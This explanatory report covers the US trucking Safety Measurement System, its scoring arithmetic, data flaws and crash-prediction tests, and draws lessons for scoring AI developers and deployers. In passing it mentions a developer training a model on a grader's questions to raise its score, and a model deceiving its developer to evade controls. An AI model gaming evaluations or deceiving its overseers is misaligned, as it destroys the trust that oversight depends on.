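# Safety scores for AI developers and deployed systems, and what trucking safety scores teach about them

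## What a safety score is and who is scored

A safety score is a number or grade for how dangerously an organisation operates, based on records of accidents, inspections or audits. Regulators use safety scores to decide where to send inspectors. Customers, insurers and lawyers also use them, sometimes for purposes the designers did not intend. The United States government has scored trucking and bus companies since 1997, and researchers, auditors and the industry itself have criticised the results in detail for much of that time. People who want to rate the makers and users of artificial intelligence are now building similar scores, some from incident reports and some from expert grades or audits.

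The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking and bus companies, produces the trucking scores. It calls these companies carriers, whether they are a single owner-driver or a fleet of tens of thousands of vehicles. Since 2010 its main scoring tool has been the Safety Measurement System (SMS). Once a month, FMCSA uses the last two years of roadside inspections and crash reports to rank carriers against others with a similar number of recorded events. It ranks them separately in seven categories: Unsafe Driving, Hours-of-Service Compliance (the limits on driving time), Vehicle Maintenance, Controlled Substances/Alcohol, Hazardous Materials Compliance, Driver Fitness and Crash Indicator. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the SMS as a "workload prioritization tool". The agency uses it to choose which carriers to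 visit, because it oversees more than half a million active carriers and cannot visit them all.

### From event to consequence

If a truck has failing brakes, the defect is the event. A state trooper trained in inspections stops the truck, finds the defect and files a violation, which becomes the record in a federal database. FMCSA weights the violation by severity and age, adjusts the carrier's total for its activity, and converts the result into the score, a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. If the percentile reaches the intervention threshold, FMCSA prioritizes the carrier for a consequence, usually a warning letter first and an investigation later. For most carriers, the threshold is 80 in Vehicle Maintenance and 65 in the three categories most closely tied to crashes. The thresholds are lower for bus companies because their crashes tend to hurt more people.

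Each link can fail. Many events are never recorded. FMCSA counts a crash only if it killed or injured someone or left a vehicle in need of a tow, so near misses are left out. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), the National Academies' outside review of the SMS, estimates that 650,000 to 700,000 police officers write the crash reports, using 51 different forms. Most of them have more urgent duties at a crash scene than collecting federal data. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body, has pointed out that inspectors often fail to report inspections that find no violations. In most categories FMCSA divides violations by inspections, so every missing clean inspection makes a carrier look worse than it is.

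An accurate record can still make a score misleading. State crash reports do not give the carrier's role in the crash, and for the first decade of the SMS, FMCSA counted a crash the same way whether the truck hit another vehicle from behind or was hit from behind. Since 2020, FMCSA has left out of the score crashes that its reviewers find the carrier could not have prevented, but only if someone applies for a review.

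It is also not obvious what a violation is evidence of. A broken lamp seldom causes a crash. FMCSA counts it anyway, on the theory that a carrier careless about lamps is probably careless about brakes, and the National Academies panel found this reasonable for a system that aims to prevent crashes more than to forecast them. The theory needs checking one category at a time, though. In a test that FMCSA published in 2014, carriers over the threshold in Driver Fitness, which covers licences, training and medical certificates, had a crash rate 9% below the national average. (The relation turned the right way round when the agency looked only at for-hire fleets made up mostly of tractor-trailers and coaches.)

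The last link, from score to consequence, fails if the warning letter or investigation changes nothing, and this is hard to detect. Carriers have fewer violations per inspection in the year after an investigation than in the year before. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because FMCSA picks carriers when their records look bad, and a better year often follows a bad one even without an investigation.

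### The score and the rating

The SMS replaced SafeStat, which FMCSA's predecessor agency introduced in 1997. SafeStat sorted a carrier's records into four areas (accidents, drivers, vehicles and safety management) and combined these into one overall score. The SMS differs in three ways, according to FMCSA's notice in the Federal Register (2010). It has seven categories instead of the four areas, it weights violations by risk, and it counts every safety violation that inspectors find. SafeStat had counted only selected moving violations and defects serious enough to take a driver or vehicle off the road immediately. FMCSA planned the switch for 30 November 2010 but made it on 12 December, after a federal appeals court rejected an attempt to block the programme. Most carriers had no rank on the first day, according to CCJ's trade press report *CSA goes live with new name*.

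FMCSA uses a separate safety fitness rating, rather than either of these systems, to decide whether a carrier may stay in business. The rules for the rating are in *Part 385* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rating follows a compliance review, in which an investigator examines the carrier's own files on drivers' hours, maintenance, driver qualifications, insurance and accidents. A Satisfactory carrier has adequate safety management controls, meaning policies and procedures that work and suit its size. A Conditional carrier has inadequate controls that could lead to violations or accidents, and an Unsatisfactory carrier has inadequate controls that have already led to them.

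The SMS is an incident-based rating, which FMCSA computes from events on the road, while the fitness rating is based on an audit of an organisation's practices. FMCSA tells carriers in its published FAQ that a company can hold a Satisfactory rating and still exceed an intervention threshold. This can happen because the SMS percentile changes every month and compares a carrier with its peers, while the fitness rating measures the carrier against a fixed standard and may date from a review several years ago.

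### Three uses and their standards of proof

How good a score has to be depends on how people use it. Choosing whom to inspect is the least demanding use, since a mistake wastes only an investigator's visit and some of the carrier's time. The SMS does this reasonably well. In the 2014 test, carriers over at least one threshold went on to have 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% more than the 2.69 for carriers over none. That difference is useful to an agency with few investigators. But a carrier with ten trucks would expect only about half a crash over the test period at the higher rate, and about a quarter of one at the lower rate. Many of the flagged companies would have had no crash, so the score is weak evidence against any one of them.

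A score meant to inform buyers must meet a higher standard, because a buyer wants to know about a particular company, and that company gets no hearing before it loses the contract. SafeStat gradually came to be used this way after the government put its results online in 1999. Insurers and shippers began to consult them routinely, and in 2009 the site recorded nearly 4 million user sessions. When FMCSA put a cautionary notice in front of the data, a trade-press column, CCJ's *I have some things to say. But first, please read my disclaimer*, observed that plaintiffs' lawyers had found the site too. In 2004 the agency had to hide the accident scores, partly because the states' crash data were incomplete. Congress went further in 2015 with the FAST Act, a transport law under which FMCSA removed freight carriers' SMS results from public view. FMCSA's *Use of SMS Data/Information*, the notice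 that still accompanies the site, warns readers against judging a carrier's overall safety from the data alone.

Taking away a company's right to operate needs the strongest proof, and the law sets out a procedure for it. FMCSA must first notify the carrier of a proposed Unsatisfactory rating and list the deficiencies. A carrier of passengers or of placarded hazardous materials then has 45 days to fix them, and any other carrier has 60. The carrier can ask for an administrative review if it thinks FMCSA made an error, or for a new rating if it has corrected the problems. FMCSA orders the carrier off the road and revokes its operating authority only after that. In 2014, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that fitness decisions also account for the limits of the available performance data.

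The evidence needed for an AI safety score also depends on how the score is used. A rough score could be enough for a regulator deciding which developer to examine first. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic products would need a better one, and a ban on a product would require findings that the company had a chance to answer.

### Five terms

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, the denominator of a rate. Four crashes in a year are alarming for a carrier with ten trucks and unremarkable for one with a thousand. FMCSA takes vehicle numbers and mileage largely from a form that carriers fill in themselves and must update every two years. *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was not enforcing updates due on or after 1 June, because it was still in transition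 to its new registration system, Motus. Some denominators will presumably become outdated as a result. For a chatbot, the exposure might be the number of sessions. Ten dangerous answers in a thousand sessions is a far higher rate than ten in a hundred million, but usually only the company knows how many sessions there were.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score today predicts which parties will have more harmful events later. The 79% gap is evidence that the SMS as a whole has predictive validity, though the Driver Fitness result is evidence that one category lacks it. A grade for AI developers would have predictive validity if developers with poor grades this year had a higher rate of serious incidents per unit of use next year than developers with better grades.

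*Data sufficiency* is the minimum number of records a party needs for its score to be meaningful. In 2016, only 39% of active carriers had enough inspections or crashes for FMCSA to score them, but those carriers ran 82% of the vehicles and had 92% of the following month's crashes. The unscored carriers were therefore mostly very small companies. Similarly, an AI scheduling assistant with one complaint in its first month has too few records to be ranked by its complaint rate.

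*Gaming* means improving a score without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. FMCSA records inspections and crashes under a carrier's registration number, so an owner who closes a company with a bad record and registers another starts with no record unless the agency connects the two. An AI developer could train a model on the questions a grader uses without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

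*Contestability* is a scored party's practical ability to see, challenge and correct the information behind its score. Carriers can challenge theirs through an online system called DataQs. If a court dismisses the ticket that came with a violation, the carrier can submit the court papers there and have the violation removed from its score. Under changes that took effect nationwide by October 2026, states must meet deadlines for these requests and explain refusals in detail (FleetOwner, *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide*, 2026). Similarly, if an AI supplier tells the authorities that a clinic misused the software, the clinic can dispute that report only if it can read it.

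### Who would be scored in AI

FMCSA scores carriers, which are companies with registration numbers, so it is fairly clear who is being scored. If an inspector assigns a violation exclusively to someone else, such as the shipper who loaded the cargo or the firm that supplied the trailer chassis, FMCSA leaves it out of the carrier's score.

An AI safety score could rate at least four things: the developer that builds a model, the model, the deployed system around the model, or the deployer that uses the system. The EU's AI Act separates most of these. Under its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and can go into many different systems. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A downstream provider builds a system on a model that may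 be another company's. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, count as systems. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and an interface.

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's model, and the agent pays a fraudster. The model may have been too easy to trick. The software firm may have left out a confirmation step, or the bank may have switched it off. The event could count against any of them, and the right denominator depends on who or what is being scored. It is all use of all its models for the developer, all use of that version for the model, the sessions of one product for the system, and its own transactions for the bank. A developer's score would average over old and new models and over careful and careless customers. The bank's score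 would reflect its safeguards, but it could become outdated as soon as the supplier replaced the underlying model. One company can also be both developer and deployer, for example when it runs a chatbot on a model it trained.

The meaning of "deployer" also varies between laws. California's law on the most advanced models, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its duties on "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under that law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the deployer is the developer. In Europe, the deployer is often the developer's customer.

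Of the four, the deployer is most like a carrier. A developer that only sells access to a model is more like a truck manufacturer, which the SMS does not score.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trucking provides plenty of data for statistical comparison. In FMCSA's data for March 2016, about 522,000 active carriers ran 4.4 million vehicles and had 7,890 crashes in the following month. The vehicles are similar enough that a brake defect means much the same thing on any of them. The companies differ more (the National Academies panel mentions cross-country freight, crews that haul harvested crops and buses for church outings), so FMCSA has to sort them into groups before comparing them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, too few to group this way. If five companies were ranked by percentile, the worst would score 100 even if all five were safe, and a company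 that slipped one place would move 20 points.

A second difference is how quickly the scored company changes. A two-year record makes sense for a carrier whose trucks, depots and managers stay roughly the same. AI companies change their systems from month to month, so two years of incidents would mostly come from software that has since been replaced or withdrawn. A window of a month or two would keep the score current but leave very few events to base it on.

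The most important difference between trucking and AI is who sees the event first. After a serious truck crash, a police officer who does not work for the carrier writes the report. With AI, the evidence is usually in the company's own logs. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One of the incidents the law lists is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which outsiders could rarely notice. Members of the public can also file reports, but the law exempts the developers' reports from public records requests. The state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they cannot be used to score a particular company. A simple count of incidents would also discourage monitoring. A carrier cannot reduce its count of serious crashes by declining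 to look for them, but an AI company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that does not, and will therefore appear more dangerous.

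## The trucking score: its records and its arithmetic

FMCSA revises the SMS in most years, usually to add or reword violations. Version 3.21, in use since May 2026, draws on four kinds of record: roadside inspections, police crash reports, investigations, and a form on which carriers report their fleet size and mileage. FMCSA produces few of these records.

### What goes in

Inspectors check more than 3 million trucks and buses a year, according to the National Academies. A full inspection covers the driver and the vehicle, while some shorter ones cover only the driver. At the time of the panel's review, an inspector could record any of 899 different violations. Inspectors choose vehicles by experience, often because a truck looks neglected or its driver is speeding, so inspections are not a random sample of traffic. In the two years to November 2015, only 61% of active carriers had an inspection.

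For the same two years, the National Academies panel counted about 6.1 million inspections that FMCSA could use in the SMS, but only 226,000 crashes. FMCSA uses crashes in the Crash Indicator category and violations in the other six.

FMCSA can flag a carrier because of what an investigation finds, whatever the carrier's percentile and even if it has had too few inspections to have one. If an investigator finds an acute violation, such as using a driver known to have tested positive for drugs, FMCSA flags the carrier in that violation's category for 12 months. A critical violation, which is a pattern of failings in the carrier's management, has the same effect if the investigator finds it more than once and in at least 10% of the records checked.

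### From violation to percentile

FMCSA first gives each violation a severity weight from 1 to 10. In Unsafe Driving, texting while driving has a weight of 10. In Vehicle Maintenance, a worn tyre has a weight of 8, a broken brake lamp 6 and badly joined air-brake tubing 4. In most categories, FMCSA adds 2 points if the violation was serious enough for the inspector to take the truck or driver off the road.

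The weights come partly from statistics and partly from judgement. Most violations are too rare to study one at a time, so FMCSA's experts grouped similar ones. Analysts then used individual drivers' histories to estimate how strongly each group was associated with crashes, and enforcement staff adjusted the results for how harmful the crashes would be. Each category has its own scale, so a 5 in Driver Fitness does not mean the same risk as a 5 in Unsafe Driving. The National Academies panel thought some violations had lower weights than others that seemed less serious.

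FMCSA counts each type of violation only once per inspection and caps the total at 30 points per inspection in any one category. It then multiplies the points by a time weight, which is 3 for inspections in the past six months, 2 for the six months before that, and 1 for the year before that. Records older than 24 months don't count.

FMCSA then divides the points by a measure of the carrier's exposure. In five of the categories this is the number of relevant inspections, including clean ones, with the same time weights:

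measure = sum of (severity weight × time weight) over all violations ÷ sum of time weights over all relevant inspections

This would not work for Unsafe Driving, because speeding is often the reason for the inspection. In that category and the Crash Indicator, FMCSA divides by fleet size times a utilization factor. Fleet size is averaged over three dates in the past 18 months, and the factor reflects how heavily the carrier uses its vehicles. If at least 70% of the fleet is tractor-trailers or coaches, the factor is 1 up to 80,000 miles per vehicle a year and rises to 1.6 at 160,000. For other fleets, it rises from 1 at 20,000 miles to 3 at 60,000. In the Crash Indicator, a crash has a severity weight of 2 if it injured or killed someone and 1 if it did not. Either weight increases by 1 if hazardous material escaped.

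Next, FMCSA groups the carrier with others that have a similar number of events, because a rate based on a handful of inspections is less reliable than one based on hundreds. Vehicle Maintenance has five groups: 5 to 10 inspections, 11 to 20, 21 to 100, 101 to 500, and more than 500. In Unsafe Driving and the Crash Indicator, the groups also separate tractor-trailer and coach fleets from the rest. FMCSA ranks the measures within each group and converts the ranks into percentiles.

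A carrier needs a minimum number of bad records before FMCSA uses its percentile. These minimums and the intervention thresholds differ between categories.

| Category | Divided by | Minimum record for a percentile | Threshold: general carriers | Threshold: hazardous materials | Threshold: passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | Fleet size and use | 3 inspections with a violation | 65 | 60 | 50 |
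| Crash Indicator | Fleet size and use | 2 crashes | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | Driver inspections | 3 inspections with a violation | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | Vehicle inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | Driver inspections | 1 inspection with a violation | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| Driver Fitness | Driver inspections | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 | 75 | 65 |
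| Hazardous Materials Compliance | Inspections of vehicles carrying placarded loads | 5 inspections with a violation | 80 | 80 | 80 |

### A worked example

Suppose an invented carrier, Tarn Freight, hauls general goods, and inspectors have checked its trucks ten times in the past two years. In Vehicle Maintenance, its record looks like this:

| Age of inspection | Finding | Severity | Time weight | Points |
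|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Worn tyre, truck taken off the road | 8 + 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 months | Dead brake lamp | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Just under 6 months | Clean | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 months | Dead brake lamp, badly joined brake tubing | 6 + 4 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 months | Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 months | Clean | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 months | Worn tyre | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 months | Badly joined brake tubing | 4 | 1 | 4 |
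| 19 months | Clean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 months | Clean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 19 | 80 |

Tarn's measure is 80 ÷ 19, or 4.21. Its percentile depends on the other carriers with 5 to 10 inspections, which are also invented here. If there are 1,000 carriers in this group, including Tarn, and Tarn has the 740th lowest measure, its percentile is 74. That is below the threshold of 80, so FMCSA does not prioritize Tarn.

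If the inspector who found nothing wrong almost six months ago had noticed a dead brake lamp, that would have added 6 × 3 = 18 points, and the measure would be 98 ÷ 19, or 5.16. If this were the 820th lowest measure in the group, Tarn would be at the 82nd percentile and could expect a warning letter. For a carrier with ten times as many inspections, spread over the two years in the same way, the same lamp would raise the measure by only 0.09 instead of 0.95.

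GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) compares a carrier that has 5 inspections with one that has 100. A single extra violation could raise the first carrier's rate 20 times as much as the second's. GAO found that rates generally become more precise at around 10 to 20 observations, but FMCSA accepts three or five inspections in most categories. Most carriers are very small, and about two-thirds of those GAO studied had fewer than four vehicles.

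The minimum also means that an unscored carrier may be very similar to a scored one. Tarn has exactly five inspections with a violation. When the oldest of these passes 24 months, Tarn will drop to four and lose its percentile, unless a new inspection has found a violation.

### Why a percentile can worsen when the carrier has not changed

A percentile is a rank, so it depends on what other carriers do. In the original example, 260 carriers had a worse measure than Tarn. If 60 of them repair their trucks and their measures fall below Tarn's 4.21, Tarn becomes 800th and its percentile rises to the threshold of 80, even though its own record hasn't changed.

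Time can have a similar effect. By next month, the clean inspection that was just under six months old will have a time weight of 2 instead of 3. The weights of Tarn's violations will not have changed, so its measure will rise to 80 ÷ 18, or 4.44. The measure falls when a violation's time weight drops and those of the clean inspections do not.

A clean inspection can push a carrier over the threshold by moving it into a different group. Suppose Tarn's eleventh inspection is clean. Its measure improves to 80 ÷ 22, or 3.64, but FMCSA now ranks it with carriers that have 11 to 20 inspections. Very high measures are less common in that group because good and bad luck even out over more inspections. If Tarn has the 830th lowest measure out of 1,000 there, its percentile rises from 74 to 83 and crosses the threshold.

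Something like this happened to a real carrier. Its representative told the National Academies panel that the carrier's percentiles had risen substantially from one month to the next, although its measures had barely changed. The company had grown slightly and moved into a generally safer group. The panel suggested comparing each carrier with those closest to it in size, which would remove most of the jumps. FMCSA approved a revised method in 2024 that would also smooth them, but version 3.21 still uses the fixed groups.

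Grouping leaves another problem, since carriers in the same group still differ in how much inspection data they have. In the Hours-of-Service Compliance category, GAO found that the carriers with the fewest inspections in each group tended to exceed the threshold more often than those with the most. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because FMCSA looks for extreme rates, and a carrier with three inspections is more likely to have one than a carrier with ten.

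Ranking suits an agency that cannot visit every carrier, and the National Academies panel argued that a fixed standard would eventually become too easy if the whole industry improved. But an independent review team had objected in 2014 that ranking discourages carriers from sharing good safety practices, because a competitor's improvement can worsen their own percentile. The panel recommended using the measure and the percentile together, and ranking carriers against the whole industry as well as against their group. This would at least let FMCSA distinguish a carrier that had become worse from one whose peers had improved.

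### Inspections differ from place to place

The arithmetic counts a violation the same in every state, but American Transportation Research Institute figures reproduced in the National Academies report suggest that violations in different states are not equivalent. In 2011, Maryland carried out 27.9 roadside inspections per million vehicle miles and Oklahoma carried out 3.7. Inspectors in Texas recorded 12.2 violations for faulty windscreen wipers per 100 relevant inspections, while those in North Dakota recorded 0.19. Differences in the condition of the wipers are unlikely to account for this 64-fold gap.

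Dividing by inspections corrects for how often a state inspects, but not for how strict its inspectors are. In Unsafe Driving, FMCSA divides by fleet size instead, which corrects for neither. A carrier that mostly drives through states where police stop many trucks for speeding will probably collect more points per vehicle than an equally careful carrier elsewhere. Speeding made up 31.7% of all driver violations in Indiana in 2010 and 4.2% in Arizona. The institute calculated that removing the differences between states would change percentiles appreciably. FMCSA cannot easily do this, because it would need to know when and where each truck drove.

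Some defects are also easier to see than others. FMCSA once had a separate category for cargo violations, and carriers with flatbed trailers had very high percentiles because an inspector can see a loose load on a flatbed but not inside a closed trailer. In 2012, FMCSA moved these violations into Vehicle Maintenance, which also covers brakes, tyres and lamps. It reported that the change reduced the bias against flatbed carriers and also identified carriers with a higher crash risk.

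Two inspectors may record the same event differently. The National Academies panel gives the example of a driver who goes too fast on a winter road and slides off it. An inspector can cite a local traffic law (severity weight 0), speeding (weight 1), or failure to take care in hazardous conditions (weight 5). In another of the panel's examples, a carrier whose driver has no medical card can receive anywhere from 1 to 8 points. These differences arose partly because inspectors used different software to turn their notes into violation codes. FMCSA has since released new inspection software, but its codes often differ from those in the existing programs, so the SMS has had to accept both.

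Unreported clean inspections are a more systematic error. A 2012 survey cited in the National Academies report found that only 10.4% of inspectors almost always filed a report when they found no violations, and 6.8% never did. If the inspector had not filed Tarn's most recent clean inspection, its measure would have been 80 ÷ 16, or 5.00, instead of 4.21, an error almost as large as the one from the extra brake lamp. The panel was not sure how common the problem still was in 2017, but it suggested making reports of clean inspections mandatory.

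FMCSA also gives no percentile to carriers whose inspections were all clean, and it leaves them out of the group when it ranks the others. The panel wanted to include them, since they show how well a carrier can do. Including them would raise every other carrier's percentile. If FMCSA added 500 spotless carriers to Tarn's group of 1,000, Tarn would go from 740th out of 1,000 (the 74th percentile) to 1,240th out of 1,500 (the 83rd). FMCSA would presumably have to raise the thresholds too, or it would flag many more carriers.

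### Violations without a citation

A violation in the SMS is something an inspector has written on an inspection report. A citation is a ticket, which the driver can contest in court. Drivers often get both, but an officer who stops a truck for speeding may record the violation and give the driver only a warning. FMCSA gives the violation its full weight either way.

Counting a violation whether or not the officer wrote a ticket makes sense for a system that looks for patterns, since the driver was speeding either way. It also keeps the score from depending on how willing local police are to write tickets. But a warning leaves the carrier with less protection than a ticket does. With a ticket, the carrier can use a dismissal to clear its record, or a conviction on a different charge to reduce the severity weight to 1. A warning produces no court decision, so the carrier has to persuade the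 state that the state's own officer was wrong, even when the warning was for texting and gave the carrier 30 points.

### Missing and late crash reports

Researchers have repeatedly found federal crash records incomplete. In the early 2000s, according to the National Academies, the federal crash file was missing between 15% and 30% of the crashes it should have contained, depending on the state. FMCSA's *Estimating Motor Carrier Management Information System Crash File Underreporting from Carrier Records* (2017), by Daniel Blower of the University of Michigan, compared six carriers' own records from 2012 to 2014 with the federal file and searched 15 state databases for the missing crashes. The federal file had only about 66% of the crashes that qualified.

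An estimated 56% of the missing crashes probably had no police report. The rest were missing because police had recorded the truck as a light vehicle or left out the carrier's registration number, or because a state's computer system had failed to pass the report on. The six carriers were volunteers, so the 66% may not hold for the whole industry. About a quarter of the crashes that the carriers thought should be in the federal file did not meet its criteria, and the carriers' own records lacked about 6% of the crashes that did.

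Crashes go missing unevenly. Reporting varies by state, and the earlier research found that it also varied by the size and type of truck. If crashes went missing evenly, every carrier would look safer by about the same amount, and the ranking would suffer less than these figures suggest. Small carriers are the most exposed to chance, because a carrier needs two crashes to get a Crash Indicator percentile. If each crash independently had a 66% chance of reaching the file, both would reach it only 44% of the time. More than half of the carriers with two crashes would then get no percentile, and those with both crashes on file would be ranked mostly against each other.

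A crash can also be in the file without counting against any carrier. Of the 312,590 crash records for the two years to November 2015, 75,399 (24%) had no carrier registration number. Not all of these are errors, because states also report crashes of trucks owned by government agencies and others that are not commercial carriers. Inspectors, who deal with carriers every day, left the number off only 8% of their reports.

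Late crash reports distort the score temporarily. FMCSA expects states to report a crash within 90 days, but a crash has its highest time weight for only the first six months. If a state takes the full 90 days, about half of that period passes before the crash affects the score. GAO found that delays varied from state to state, so carriers in slow states have an advantage until their crashes are reported.

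FMCSA has pressed states to improve their crash records. *State Safety Data Quality (SSDQ) Measures* describes its ratings of how complete and timely those records are. For fatal crashes, FMCSA compares the number a state has reported with the number in a separate national register of road deaths. An older GAO report found that states had recently become faster at reporting crashes and were reporting more of them. The 66% figure is from later, so a large gap remained despite any improvement.

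### Fleet data from the carrier

An error in a carrier's stated fleet size or mileage directly affects its scores in Unsafe Driving and the Crash Indicator. The National Academies panel pointed out that a 10% error in the denominator causes an error of about 10% in the measure, which can change the percentile substantially. This dependence on stated figures also gives carriers a reason to overstate their mileage.

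Many carriers do not report their mileage. GAO found that more than 50% of the carriers in its data from December 2007 to June 2011 had reported none. The National Academies panel found that in the two years to November 2015, 7.8% of carriers failed to report mileage and another 5.1% reported zero. Reporting may have improved between the two periods, but the studies also selected their carriers differently. The panel also found substantial differences between the mileage figures carriers reported and those investigators had collected. It called this finding only suggestive because it could not tell whether the two sets of figures covered the same period.

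A carrier that forgets to report its mileage usually raises its own Unsafe Driving measure. Suppose Tarn has an average of 11 tractor-trailers, each driven 100,000 miles a year. Its utilization factor is 1.15, so FMCSA divides its Unsafe Driving points by 12.65. If Tarn has not reported any mileage in the past 24 months, FMCSA resets the factor to 1 and divides by 11. Tarn's measure is then 15% higher for the same driving.

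FMCSA knows that some of the figures are wrong and limits their effect in two ways. If a carrier's mileage exceeds 200,000 per vehicle, FMCSA ignores it and sets the factor to 1. Carriers that do drive their trucks that far, for example by having two drivers take turns, lose the adjustment although they need it most. Since July 2025, FMCSA has also removed carriers with an Unsafe Driving measure of 250 or more from the ranking, so that erroneous data do not affect the other carriers in the group. It gives the removed carriers a percentile of 100, the worst possible, even though it suspects that their data are wrong.

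## Whether the trucking score predicts crashes

Researchers usually test the SMS by using old records to work out which carriers it would have flagged on some past date, then counting the crashes those carriers had afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from four tests published between 2011 and 2014. In all four, flagged carriers as a group went on to have more crashes than other carriers, but there is disagreement about what that proves about any individual carrier.

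### The four tests

The University of Michigan ran the first test for FMCSA before the SMS went national. In *Evaluation of the CSA 2010 Operational Model Test* (2011), Green and Blower scored 473,847 carriers on their records as of February 2008 and followed them for 18 months, to July 2009. They used carriers from states outside FMCSA's pilot programme, so the pilot's new warning letters could not affect the results. The 44,881 carriers over at least one threshold had 4.94 crashes per 100 vehicles, and the rest had 2.09.

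The American Transportation Research Institute's 2012 study covered the five categories that were then public and compared flagged carriers only with other carriers that had scores. According to GAO, the flagged carriers had 1.3 to 1.7 times the crash rate of the others in four categories and 0.87 times in Driver Fitness. The institute also found that crash risk rose with the number of categories in which a carrier was flagged.

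The 79% figure comes from the Volpe Center's *Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014). Volpe, a research centre within the US transport department, calculated scores for January 2011 from the previous two years' records, then counted crashes over the 18 months to June 2012. The test included 278,318 carriers, which had 105,985 crashes. Carriers with no flags had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.26 for those flagged in one category, 5.77 for two, and 7.17 for five or more.

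Volpe also tested the "high-risk" label, which FMCSA used at the time to decide which carriers to send an investigator to. A carrier got the label if it was over the threshold in four categories, or if it had a percentile of at least 85 in Unsafe Driving, Hours-of-Service Compliance or the Crash Indicator and was over the threshold in one other category. The 5,654 high-risk carriers had 7.33 crashes per 100 vehicles, more than twice the average of 3.43.

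A month later, GAO published its own test, using a version of the SMS it had rebuilt from FMCSA's documentation. It scored 314,757 carriers on records from December 2007 to December 2009 and followed them to June 2011. High-risk carriers as a group had 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 3.55 for the other scored carriers, a result much like Volpe's. But only 39% of the 7,201 high-risk carriers had crashed at all.

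The results by category are below. The three tests use different comparisons, so the columns should not be read against each other.

| Category | Green and Blower: crash rate of flagged carriers relative to carriers with no flags | Volpe Center: crash rate of flagged carriers relative to the average | GAO: crashes per 100 vehicles, over / under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | 3.56 times | 93% higher | 7.13 / 3.55 |
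| Crash Indicator | 3.51 times | 85% higher | 7.19 / 3.21 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | 2.99 times | 83% higher | 6.63 / 3.62 |
| Vehicle Maintenance | 2.33 times | 65% higher | 5.56 / 3.64 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | 3.14 times | 34% higher | 3.24 / 5.21 |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | Not yet a category | 31% higher | 5.47 / 3.46 |
| Driver Fitness | 1.46 times | 9% lower | 2.87 / 3.94 |

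Flagged carriers might have more crashes per vehicle simply because their trucks drive further, so Volpe adjusted for mileage. It also separated tractor-trailer and coach fleets, which averaged 5.20 crashes per 100 adjusted vehicles, from other fleets, which averaged 1.43. Most of the association between flags and crashes remained. Among tractor-trailer and coach fleets over the Unsafe Driving threshold, those with the fewest recorded violations had a crash rate of 10.49 and those with the most had a rate of 6.22, both above average. But among the other fleets, the 36 flagged carriers with the most violations had a rate of 1.42, almost exactly the average, so the flag did not predict more crashes for them.

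The unflagged carriers also include many with too few inspections to be scored, and some of these may barely operate. We can exclude all the unscored carriers using GAO's figures. In its replication, carriers over at least one threshold had 5.08 crashes per 100 vehicles, which is still 84% higher than the rate of about 2.76 for the other scored carriers.

The true gap may be larger than Volpe's 79%, because FMCSA was already acting on the scores during the follow-up period. It sent almost 41,000 warning letters in the 2011 fiscal year. If the letters made flagged carriers safer, they would have narrowed the measured gap and made the SMS look less accurate.

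### The categories that do not predict crashes

Whether carriers flagged for Driver Fitness crash less than others depends partly on which carriers they are compared with. In Volpe's data, the flagged carriers had 3.11 crashes per 100 vehicles, which is 9% below the average for all carriers but 16% above the rate for carriers with no flags. The second comparison is misleading because three in four carriers over the Driver Fitness threshold were also over another threshold, and would be expected to crash more anyway. GAO made a fairer comparison, with other carriers that have a Driver Fitness score, and found that the flagged carriers' crash rate was 27% lower.

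The exception for for-hire tractor-trailer and coach fleets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Volpe found it by searching parts of the industry for a better result after the main one came out negative. It would need confirming on new data.

Volpe argued that the category is still useful because drivers should be properly licensed and medically fit. An earlier analysis of individual drivers had also found that most Driver Fitness violations were associated with crashes. Both points may be right, but neither shows that a carrier's Driver Fitness percentile predicts its crashes.

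Volpe's test makes the Controlled Substances/Alcohol percentile look more predictive than it is, because Volpe also counted carriers flagged by investigations. Only 440 of the 2,914 carriers flagged in this category exceeded the percentile threshold. Those 440 had about 1.7 crashes per 100 vehicles, half the average, although ten of them accounted for most of the crashes. The whole group's higher crash rate therefore came from carriers that investigators had flagged. Roadside inspectors seldom catch a driver who has been drinking or taking drugs, and most of the rules in this category concern the carrier's testing programme, which they cannot see at the roadside.

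In the Hazardous Materials Compliance category, a carrier's percentile had almost no relation to its later crashes. Volpe replied that the category is meant to reduce the harm a crash does, and showed that carriers with high percentiles went on to have more hazardous-materials violations. That test is much easier to pass, and it shows that carriers keep breaking the same rules, but not that their crashes do more harm.

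### What a small carrier's crashes can show

Volpe's average of 3.43 crashes per 100 vehicles covers 18 months, so the annual figure is about 2.3. A carrier with five trucks and average risk would expect 5 × 0.0343 = 0.17 crashes in the 18 months. If crashes happen independently, the chance of having none is

e^(−0.17) = 84%

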